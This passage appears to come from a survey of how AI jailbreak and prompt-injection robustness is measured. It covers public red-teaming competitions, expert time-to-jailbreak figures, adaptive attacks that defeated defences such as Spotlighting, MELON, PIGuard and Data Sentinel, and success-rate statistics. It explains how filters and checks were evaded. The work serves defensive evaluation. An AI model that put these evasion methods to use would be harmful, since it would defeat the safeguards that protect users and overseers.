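The staff first spent several days repairing AgentDojo, the simulation they used, and adding new attack goals. One was to make the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address. Another was to make it send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet.

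The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt averaged 57% across five goals, but this figure is hard to interpret because the goals were so different. One was to send a stranger an innocuous email, and another was to steal the user's files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The theft succeeded much less often, though a company would worry far more about it.

CAISI then tried each attack 25 times, and the average share that worked at least once rose to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, almost all of the attacks would have worked at least once. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in cases where the attack hardly ever worked. In those cases, an attacker would do better to rewrite the attack than to repeat it, but this part of the exercise did not test rewriting.

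### Expert hours as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which helped with that exercise, has experts look for universal jailbreaks and records how long they take. To count, a jailbreak must reliably extract forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. According to its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a new jailbreak for each would make the attack slow and expensive. OpenAI also thinks any model probably has some universal jailbreaks.

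| What the experts attacked | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Biological safeguards of a leading system | 10 minutes |
| Biological safeguards of another, released six months later | Over 7 hours |
| One system's safeguards, biological and other | About 5 hours and about 10 minutes |
| Recent systems from different companies | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |
| Cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 (2026) | 6 hours |

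The first two rows come from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which describes the change as a fortyfold rise in expert effort. The experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. They broke the first system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent one for the second. If someone had already published that attack, the experts might again have needed only minutes. The rise therefore partly reflects which attacks were already public, although withstanding every known attack is also a real improvement.

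The next two rows are from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the UK AISI team. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". He credits the progress mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards, such as separate classifiers for biological requests, and much less to models becoming more capable. That would explain why the same system could take hours to break on one subject and minutes on another. His team also develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improve, so withstanding a more skilled team for seven hours may represent more protection than seven hours would have a year earlier.

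The 2026 figure of six hours comes from OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5. UK AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent sessions. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. Six hours is close to the earlier figure of over seven, but the earlier figure was for biology and this one is for cyberattacks, so comparing them does not show whether safeguards got better or worse in between.

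An outsider would probably need longer than these experts, who sometimes get a lot of help. In a collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal policy guidance, unreleased prototypes and models without some of their guardrails. It also let the testers read its safety monitors' reasoning, and switched off some defences so that the testers could test others separately.

The time attacks take is harder to interpret when some of them fail. In Scale AI's experiment, people broke RR least often, but their successful attacks on it were quicker on average than those on LAT or Cygnet. These averages left out every failed attempt, including those that used the full 30 minutes. UK AISI has not had this problem because its experts have always succeeded. If they ever fail, the useful figure will be the number of hours they spent before giving up.

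### How a public competition works

Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions on its Arena website since September 2024. The first drew 631 people, who made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models (Gray Swan, 2024). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger one, held in March and April 2025 with UK AISI as main sponsor. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. The paper reports that they achieved more than 62,000 breaks, the Arena's word for attacks that the judges accept, and broke every model in every kind of scenario set for it.

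Anyone could enter, and the organisers hid the models' names. In the later competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, each entrant saw a different set of invented names, in alphabetical order, with the first one selected by default. This spread the entrants across the models, and most had between 130 and 160 different attackers. Otherwise, many people might have started with a famous model or one they had heard was weak.

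The entrants in the later competition saw the whole conversation that their text would enter and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to find these things out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability in a single turn. That claim is too strong, because the entrants were not necessarily more skilled than real attackers, and better attackers with the same information might have done more damage.

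Entrants could read the agent's response to each attempt before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and the judges accepted 8,648 of 67,634 submissions, or roughly one in eight. In most scenarios, the judges were a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model that checked whether the agent's final reply would have alerted the user.

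In the 2025 competition, entrants could also appeal against the automatic judge. Gray Swan (2025) says that UK AISI handled all the manual reviews. Appeals can correct wrongly rejected breaks, but entrants have no reason to report breaks that the judge accepted by mistake. Gray Swan's researchers filtered the attacks with a stricter judge before reusing them as a benchmark.

The attack success rate per attempt in 2025 ranged from 1.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning to 6.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives an overall figure of 12.7%, but 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%, so the higher figure must come from a different calculation. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Breaks rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that entrants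 were running out of successful attacks.

### What the prizes reward

Competition entrants look for attacks that win prizes. If a competition paid a bonus for the shortest successful attack, entrants would shorten any attack that worked. A developer who studied the results might then conclude that attackers in general favour short messages, and build a filter that misses long ones.

The 2025 competition paid out $171,800, mostly for achievements other than final rank. It gave prizes for being the first to break a particular model in a particular scenario, for achieving many breaks, for a newcomer's first break, and for finding harmless requests that a model refused. The overall winner received $2,000 for coming first and about $5,300 in other prizes. The person in fourth place earned $9,262, the most of anyone in the top ten. The top ten also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and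 UK AISI.

The competition ranked people by their number of distinct breaks. The top five all finished with exactly 924, so speed decided their order. That total equals 44 scenarios multiplied by 21 models, which suggests that they had broken almost everything available. The count could no longer show which of them was the best attacker. It also gave them little reason to look for a second way of breaking the same model in the same scenario, which a developer would want to know about.

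The definition of success affects the results just as much. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the requirement to hide the action from the user. Without that requirement, its attack success rate (ASR) would have been nearly twice as high, and entrants would have had no reason to work on concealment.

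### From competition attacks to private tests

Gray Swan reuses the entrants' successful attacks. It selected 4,700 from the 2025 competition, with up to five for each combination of model and scenario. Most models, including models that had not taken part, failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 of these attacks per scenario. Dziemian and colleagues built a similar set of 2,679 attacks.

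Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a website that publishes new models' results on 17 benchmarks and draws attacks from the Arena. The company keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

People found the attacks adaptively, but replaying them on a new model is a static test. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed them, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. Entrants had written some of the attacks specifically for the older model, but those make up at most about 14% of the set, so they explain less than half of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro is probably harder to break, but the comparison doesn't measure what the same people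 would have achieved if they had spent three weeks attacking it.

Companies being tested still receive attacks from the competitions, even when the test items are kept private. Gray Swan gave the 2025 competition's co-sponsoring labs the full set of attacks, and after the later competition it gave labs the attacks on their own models and on open models. This helps the labs fix weaknesses, but a sponsor's next model may have been trained on attacks much like those in a private test, so its score could improve more than its resistance to a new attacker.

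New competitions are a check on this. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, entrants attacked 24 models, and the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Developers can also combine old and new attacks themselves. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier tests and ran new automated attacks.

### Cost, skill and repetition

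Li and colleagues note that large human exercises are rare outside industry because they cost so much. Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its biggest prize fund so far, $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The competition focused on prompt injection and released new scenarios each week. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers one of the models that took part, entrants attacked agents inside the same kind of software that companies use in their products.

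Such tests are also harder to enter than the early ones. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent can involve setting up a test environment and planting text or images where the agent will find them. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this. The new Arena therefore has practice challenges and training certificates for beginners. For more sensitive work, Gray Swan runs private competitions in which vetted people sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models that have no guardrails.

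Skill varies widely even among people who enter competitions. One set of totals on the tracker lists 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 had achieved a break. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of the five each came from a single person. If one of those people had not taken part, the competition might have missed a weakness that many models share.

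Such an exercise is hard to repeat because the same people would remember what worked, and different people would bring different skills. The attacks don't always work again either. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a sample of successful attacks on the same model, up to half failed for some Claude and GPT models. The overall ASR per attempt was about 3.4% in the 2025 competition and 3.2% in the later one, but the models, scenarios and rules had all changed, so the similar rates don't show that security stayed the same. Comparisons between models in the same competition are more reliable.

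Entrants to public competitions are also self-selected. Prizes and job interviews attract people who are willing to disclose their methods to the companies whose systems they attack. Someone with an attack worth more than the prize has good reason not to enter.

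## How defences hold up when the attack is adapted to them

Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defences using automated attacks and a public contest. They released the study in October 2025, and USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, published it in 2026. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

No single benchmark suited all twelve defences, so the team mostly followed each designer's own procedure and picked the attack that seemed most likely to work. They tested eight prompt-injection defences on 80 cases from AgentDojo, leaving out its banking tasks as less realistic. They attacked these eight with an evolutionary search and counted a case as a successful attack if any of up to 800 queries worked. The fixed attack used for comparison was a single template that comes with AgentDojo. The team attacked the other four defences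 with reinforcement learning. Two of these are designed to stop jailbreaks and were tested on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The other two are designed to stop prompt injection in simple tasks without tools.

### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting puts markers around text so the model can tell the user's instructions from outside material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Nasr and colleagues report that the fixed attack succeeded in as few as 1% of cases against these defences, while their search succeeded in 95% or more.

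The 1% figure needs care because it comes from using Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded in 28% of cases with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so Spotlighting did almost nothing for that model even against the fixed attack. The search succeeded in 99% of cases with Spotlighting and 100% without it.

The results for GPT-5 Mini are less bleak. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defence. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. Results vary between runs of the search, but the drop from 75% to 47% looks too large to be due to chance alone. Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger budget to raise all of these figures.

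A model protected in this way still has to read the attacker's text and decide whether to obey it. Repeating the user's request helps little if the injection appears to be part of carrying out that request. The third defence of this kind, RPO, uses an algorithm to find a system prompt that blocks a collection of known jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning broke it on 98% of HarmBench requests, and a gradient attack broke it on 96%.

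Some added instructions hold up better than others, and a fixed test may not show which. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compares Spotlighting with a self-reminder, a note after the user's message that tells the model to decline harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, with one fixed prompt for each of 300 HarmBench requests, the attack success rate was 7.0% for Spotlighting and 8.0% for the self-reminder. An attacking model with up to ten attempts per request raised the rates to 31.3% for Spotlighting and 16.3% for the self-reminder.

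Bayoumi and colleagues describe this as a fixed test ranking two defences in the wrong order. That slightly overstates the result, since the one-point difference was well within chance and the fixed test showed no real difference. They suggest that an attacker can argue a model out of treating a message as data more easily than out of a safety obligation. However, on Qwen2.5-7B the self-reminder (60.3%) did no better than Spotlighting (56.7%), so this explanation must be incomplete.

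### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers alters the model's internal response to harmful requests, and StruQ trains the model to follow only the part of the prompt reserved for instructions. Nasr and colleagues broke both defences in every case they tested. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but in the retest the rate was 5% with the fixed template and 96% with the search.

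All three defences train the model on attacks prepared largely in advance, and the model learns to resist attacks that resemble them. Similarly, in image research, adversarial training gave real protection only when an algorithm searched for new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack the algorithm searched for.

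Shah and colleagues tested a different approach, called consistency training. The model trains on pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an attack added, and learns to treat both alike. In the output version, BCT, it learns to answer the attacked prompt with the response that the original model gave to the clean one. In the activation version, ACT, it learns to match its internal values just before responding to the attacked prompt with those for the clean prompt.

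On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT on all three fixed sets of prompt injections. On one of them, AlpacaFarm, the attack success rate was 27.6% with BCT and 39.3% with ACT. Shah and colleagues then trained an attacking model against each defence on AlpacaFarm tasks, and the success rate was 57.4% with BCT and 37.0% with ACT. A developer who relied on the fixed tests would have chosen BCT, even though the trained attacks broke it more often.

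ACT's adaptive figure (37.0%) is slightly lower than its fixed one (39.3%), although the attacker had eight tries at each task. The trained attacker evidently missed some attacks that the fixed templates already contained, so 37.0% underestimates ACT's weakness. The ranking still reverses with the fixed figure. But ACT also lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on ordinary classification tasks from 88.8% to 72.1%, compared with 86.0% for BCT.

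Neither version protected Gemma-4-E4B from the trained attacker, whose injections succeeded on nearly every task, although the fixed AlpacaFarm attacks succeeded only 2–3% of the time. ACT did much better against jailbreaks. On three of five models, an attacker with 40 attempts at each harmful request succeeded on at most 1% of requests, compared with 94% or more on the undefended models. This is among the strongest results for any trained defence against an attacker that learns, but the attacker was a fairly small model trained on only 15 requests. ACT also lowered those three models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by five to eight points.

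*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* argues that defences should judge whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot change. It says most defences instead judge whether a text resembles an injection, which an attacker can disguise by rewording it. The paper's defence, RETA, trains a model to reason about whether each action follows from the request before taking it. The training attacks come from a model that earns extra reward for strategies not already in the collection, because a defender trained on many versions of one trick learns to resist only that trick.

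Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against the RETA defence, with average success rates of 2.9% and 3.8% on two small models. RETA's designers went further than many by testing it against adaptive attacks, but they ran the tests themselves, and nobody in the study had a strong interest in breaking it.

### Commercial models

Companies train their models on known jailbreaks too, and by 2026 this had blocked many old attacks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

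Six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8, or 0.17%. TAP, which builds a tree of attacks from the target's replies, succeeded on 8.5% of requests. The first rate is per attempt, but each request went through all six disguises, so the fixed disguises succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests. On Fable 5, the fixed disguises succeeded in 0.04% of attempts and TAP on 5.0% of requests.

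The gap depends heavily on which fixed attack is used. Franco also tried PAP, a static attack in which a model rewrites the request once to make it more persuasive and never sees the reply. PAP succeeded on 3.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1. TAP succeeded on 8.8% of requests to Fable 5.1, so adapting raised the attacker's success rate by only about one percentage point.

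Fable 5.1 had the highest rates of the three, but it also faced a newer attacking model, so the study can't show whether it is weaker than Fable 5. Part of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 came from answering less often. It responded to 56% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models did respond, TAP succeeded about 10% of the time on both. Leaving a harmful request unanswered still prevents misuse, but the test included only harmful requests, so it can't show whether Fable 5 also turned away honest users.

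### Filters

A filter is usually a separate, smaller model that looks for attacks in what the main model reads or writes. Nasr and colleagues attacked four such filters, each protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their search for successful attacks worked in at least 90% of cases against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard.

Even the fixed attack succeeded in 26% of cases with PromptGuard and 28% with Model Armor, compared with 30% with no filter. PIGuard blocked it completely, but cut the share of ordinary user tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Many of the successful injections contained nothing that looks harmful out of context, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also remove a lot of legitimate text.

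*AutoDojo* reported lower ASRs against PIGuard with a weaker attacker, which ran for six rounds and saw only how often each injection worked. This adaptive attack raised ASR from 0% under the fixed attack to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, but only to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Attacks also tend to succeed more often when the user leaves more for the agent to decide. If a user asks an assistant to change their address and gives the new one, the request contains everything the assistant needs. If they ask it to do whatever is on a to-do list, an outsider who can edit the list can add a task that looks like any other. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, *AutoDojo*'s attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request specified everything and 54.2% of those where it left the action open, though the second figure is based on only 24 cases from four user requests. A second benchmark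 showed the same pattern in two of its three sets of tasks.

Checking the model's output avoids one weakness of checking its input, because the attacker's text is no longer there to influence the decision. Bayoumi and colleagues propose a layered defence that combines two input measures, Spotlighting and a self-reminder, with an output check in which the same model rereads its answer in a new conversation. On Qwen2.5-7B, Spotlighting alone allowed 20.3% of the fixed attacks through. Adding the self-reminder reduced this only to 18.3%, because the two input measures tend to fail on the same requests. Adding the output check as well reduced it to 9.7%.

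With ten attempts per request, the attacker still beat the layered defence on 45.0% of requests for Qwen and 11.7% for Llama. Each model checks its own answers, so a model that is poor at recognising harm is also a poor checker. The defence also increased refusals on a test of safe questions worded to sound dangerous, from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama. Most of the extra refusals came from the input measures, so the output check alone might be a better trade-off.

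An earlier version applied the input measures only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests safe, and these requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues dropped the classifier and applied the measures to every request.

### Hidden checks

Two of the twelve defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. One of them, Data Sentinel, checks whether a piece of text stops a detector model from repeating a secret key. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker that got past the check and switched the main model to a different task, such as detecting spam instead of judging a text's mood. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

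MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the material probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of this design. It found, by trial and error, injections that took effect only in the first run. An attacking model with knowledge of the design tried to produce such injections from the start and reached 95%. Comparing the two runs works only if an injection behaves the same way in both, which the attacker can avoid when writing it.

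### Designs that limit the agent

Some designers assume that injections will get through, so they restrict what injections can do. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request before the system reads any outside material. A second model extracts information from that material but cannot use any tools. CaMeL also checks where the details of each action came from. If a user asks an assistant to email the notes in a file to a colleague, the program specifies the recipient before the system reads the file. An injection in the file can therefore change the content of the notes but cannot add a recipient.

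Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their retest because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their chosen cases. A fair test would need cases in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads. *AutoDojo* tested CaMeL against both a fixed attack and an adaptive one. Neither ever succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, and neither had a success rate above 1.8% on any of four other models.

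CaMeL sharply reduced the number of tasks the models completed. Without any attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 66.7% of user tasks on its own and 26.3% with CaMeL. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 70.2% to 40.4%, although *AutoDojo*'s attacks succeeded against it only 1.8% of the time with no defence. A company using Haiku would have lost nearly half of its completed tasks for very little measured protection, though the benefit might have been larger against a stronger attacker. In an earlier evaluation on AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark, CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero for every model but completed no tasks.

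Lighter restrictions also held up fairly well. ROPE blocks an action if a sensitive detail, such as an account number, comes from outside material instead of from the user. With ROPE, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 6.4% of the time and the adaptive one 4.4%, and the model still completed 59.6% of tasks. ROPE and *AutoDojo* share four authors, so an independent test would be useful. Progent, which checks actions against rules, had similar results on AgentDojo, where the adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time. On AgentDyn, however, Progent cut the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%.

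Shkolnikov's *Composable Trust* proves that part of its defence holds. The defence gives each input a level of trust based on its source, and anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest of their levels. Ordinary code then decides which task to run and whether to allow an action. Because there are only a few levels, Shkolnikov could check every combination and prove that untrusted text can neither change the task nor authorise an action. The proof assumes that the code and the labels are sound.

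The proof does not cover what the model writes, so there the design relies on stripping commands out of untrusted text. In one example, a web page about the Sydney Opera House contains a planted command and a true statement about guided tours. The model mentions the tours in its answer, attributes the information to a web source and does not follow the command.

This defence raised the share of held-out injections that failed from 27% to 94%, and 87% failed against an adaptive attacker. The quality of ordinary answers fell by about 4%. That drop is much smaller than CaMeL's, but it is a drop in the quality of written answers, not in the number of tasks an agent completes. Neither design makes it both easy and safe to let outside text influence an action, which an assistant must do if it should pay whatever amount an invoice states.

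### People against the same defences

More than 500 people took part in Nasr and colleagues' contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. The entrants beat all 40 challenges, which covered ten models and five defences. They produced 265 successful injections against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

The success rates per submission are harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions worked without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, but Spotlighting is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest paid $200 for the shortest successful injection in each challenge, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions, and they could also reuse what had worked elsewhere. MELON is the clearest exception, cutting the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%.

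The team could compare people with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search, and several runs would probably have narrowed the gap. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two more combinations than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A single run of the search therefore did about as well as one strong contestant, and the crowd's advantage came largely from its size and variety.

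### Fixed and adaptive results together

The table gives a selection of results. For Composable Trust, the ASR is the share of injections that affected the answer.

| Study | Defence and model | Fixed ASR | Adaptive ASR | Adaptive attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Spotlighting, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | Up to 800 queries |
| | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | Up to 800 queries |
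| | PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | Up to 800 queries |
| | MELON, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | Up to 800 queries |
| *AutoDojo* | Spotlighting, GPT-4o-mini | 51.7% | 46.8% | Six rounds |
| | PIGuard, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28.0% | Six rounds |
| | Progent, GPT-4o-mini | 8.2% | 7.7% | Six rounds |
| | CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | Six rounds |
| Shah and colleagues | BCT, GPT-OSS-20B (injections) | 27.6% | 57.4% | Eight tries by a trained attacker |
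| | ACT, GPT-OSS-20B (injections) | 39.3% | 37.0% | Eight tries by a trained attacker |
| Bayoumi and colleagues | Self-reminder, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 16.3% | Up to ten attempts |
| | Layered, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0% | 11.7% | Up to ten attempts |
| | Layered, Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7% | 45.0% | Up to ten attempts |
| Franco | Claude Opus 4.8's own safeguards | 0.17% | 8.5% | Three-level tree |
| Shkolnikov | Composable Trust, Gemma 4 26B | 6% | 13% | Adaptive red-teaming |

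Rows from different studies are not comparable because the tasks, models and attackers differ. PIGuard, for example, appears twice, with adaptive ASRs of 71% and 28.0%, and neither is the single correct figure.

Even within a row, the two rates may be calculated differently. Shah and colleagues' fixed ASR is an average over single attempts, but their adaptive ASR counts a task as broken if any of eight attempts worked. An attack with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time ($1-0.9^8$), so some of the gap between the two rates can come from the difference in counting.

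In the task-alignment study, the average gap of 20.1 percentage points between fixed and adaptive attacks probably comes partly from the choice of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

*AutoDojo*'s negative gaps have a simpler cause. Its search starts from existing attacks but has to return a new one, even if an old one works better. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded in 54.5% of cases and the new injections in 36.2%. The fixed attack is a blunt command, which works well on a system that doesn't filter commands. The new injections were subtler, which made them less effective without any benefit in return. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the better estimate for each defence. Requiring a new attack does make it possible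 to measure what the search itself contributed, and against Progent and ROPE on GPT-4o-mini it contributed nothing within six rounds.

### Feedback or more attempts

An adaptive attacker usually gets more attempts than a fixed test allows and also gets information from the replies. Bayoumi and colleagues separated these two advantages on a random sample of 100 harmful requests to Qwen. In one condition, the attacking model never saw the replies and learned only that each attempt had failed.

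| Attacker | No defence | Layered defence |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 33 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
| Up to ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Up to ten attempts, replies visible | 72 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

The attacker achieved 30 of the 37 extra successes against the layered defence without seeing the replies. The other seven could be due to chance, but a sample of 100 could also miss a real effect of that size. The attacking model was small and may have made poor use of the replies. The defence also returned a refusal when it blocked an answer, which gives an attacker little useful information.

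Jain and colleagues' result in *Adaptive Adversaries* seems to point the other way, since attackers with no record of their earlier attempts never won. Without the record, every attempt was in effect a first attempt, and fifteen first attempts by the same model are likely to resemble one another. Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker could still see its own failed attempts when the replies were hidden, so it could try something else. The models and tasks also differed, but the two results are consistent if much of the benefit comes from not repeating earlier attempts.

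Other evidence suggests that the first few new attempts matter most. In Franco's tests, about half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at the first level of the tree, when the attacking model had little or no feedback. *AutoDojo*'s ASR against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini was 26.0% after two rounds and only 30.8% after twelve. Giving its attacking model more feedback, including the filter's scores, lowered the ASR from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacking model optimised its injections to get past the filter, and the agent then ignored them.

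Feedback matters more when few attacks can work. PIGuard had learned to recognise a certain style of injection, and many other styles get past it. Data Sentinel, however, requires an attack to do two things at once, and Nasr and colleagues' attacker failed almost completely until it found a few partial successes to build on. Kaneko and Baldwin also found that attackers who saw more of the model's output needed far fewer queries.

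Developers are therefore unlikely to protect a weak defence by making its refusals vaguer. Testers who cannot run a live search can still improve their tests with little extra work by having a model write ten different attacks for each goal and counting the goal as reached if any of them works. A method close to this came within seven requests of the adaptive result on Qwen, but it would probably have found no successful attacks against Data Sentinel.

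## Measuring the result: success rates, cost and error

Ten attacks do better than one partly because the attacker gets more chances. If every attempt has the same chance of success, $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A developer may report an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% and a critic 63% for the same system, but only the critic's figure accounts for repeated attempts.

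### Some goals never break

The formula overestimates the attack success rate (ASR) over repeated attempts when some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose an attacker always succeeds on 10 of 100 tasks and never on the other 90. The ASR is 10% on the first attempt and stays at 10% however many more the attacker makes, but the formula gives 65% after ten attempts and over 99% after 50.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show on Llama 2 chat models that counting successes per attempt and per request can give different results. They sent each of 100 harmful requests 49 times under each of 49 settings, some of which made the model's choice of words more random. Under nearly all the settings, about 20% of single attempts succeeded, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the randomness. Randomness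 made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had practically never worked. The average therefore hardly changed, while many of the requests with a small chance succeeded at least once over 49 attempts.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes a common pattern between the two extremes. If many requests have almost no chance of succeeding on any one attempt, the share still unbroken falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts, which is much slower than the formula predicts. With a power of one half, for example, the attacker must quadruple the total number of attempts each time to halve the number of unbroken requests. Testers can show which pattern their results follow by reporting the ASR per goal after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

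Simply repeating a request is also an attack, and a new method should have to beat it. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with highly random sampling and no jailbreak. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. An earlier study of the same model, with about 50 attempts per request, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used slightly different judges, and some of the 160 requests were fairly innocent, but the jailbreaks added surprisingly little to what repetition achieved alone.

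Newer systems are much less vulnerable to repetition. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues sent each of 360 harmful requests ten times to four flagship models, again without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

### What a run of failures shows

If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate may still be above zero. To find a 95% upper limit, testers look for the rate at which 1,000 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

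$$(1-p)^{1{,}000}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.003.$$

The limit is therefore about 0.3%. For any large number of trials $n$, the limit is close to $3/n$, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

The limit applies only to attacks drawn at random in the same way, so it does not cover attacks that use other techniques. FAR.AI, for example, tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so if 0.3% of them worked, about 300,000 universal jailbreaks would remain to be found.

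An upper confidence limit that assumes independent trials doesn't apply directly to an adaptive search, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. If ten searches make 100 attempts each and every search pursues a single idea, the tester has tried something closer to ten attacks than 1,000. With no successes in ten independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 26%.

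### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues used their static sweep to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Their 67 techniques consist of 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as an appeal to false authority, 17 transformations such as encodings, and 6 follow-up messages. A program combined them at random into 1,000 variants, and one experienced tester designed another 500.

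The attack goals were the 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state a harmful purpose, and the rest are technical requests with no stated purpose, which outside specialists reviewed. A variant counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 54 of the 72 goals (75%) in one domain.

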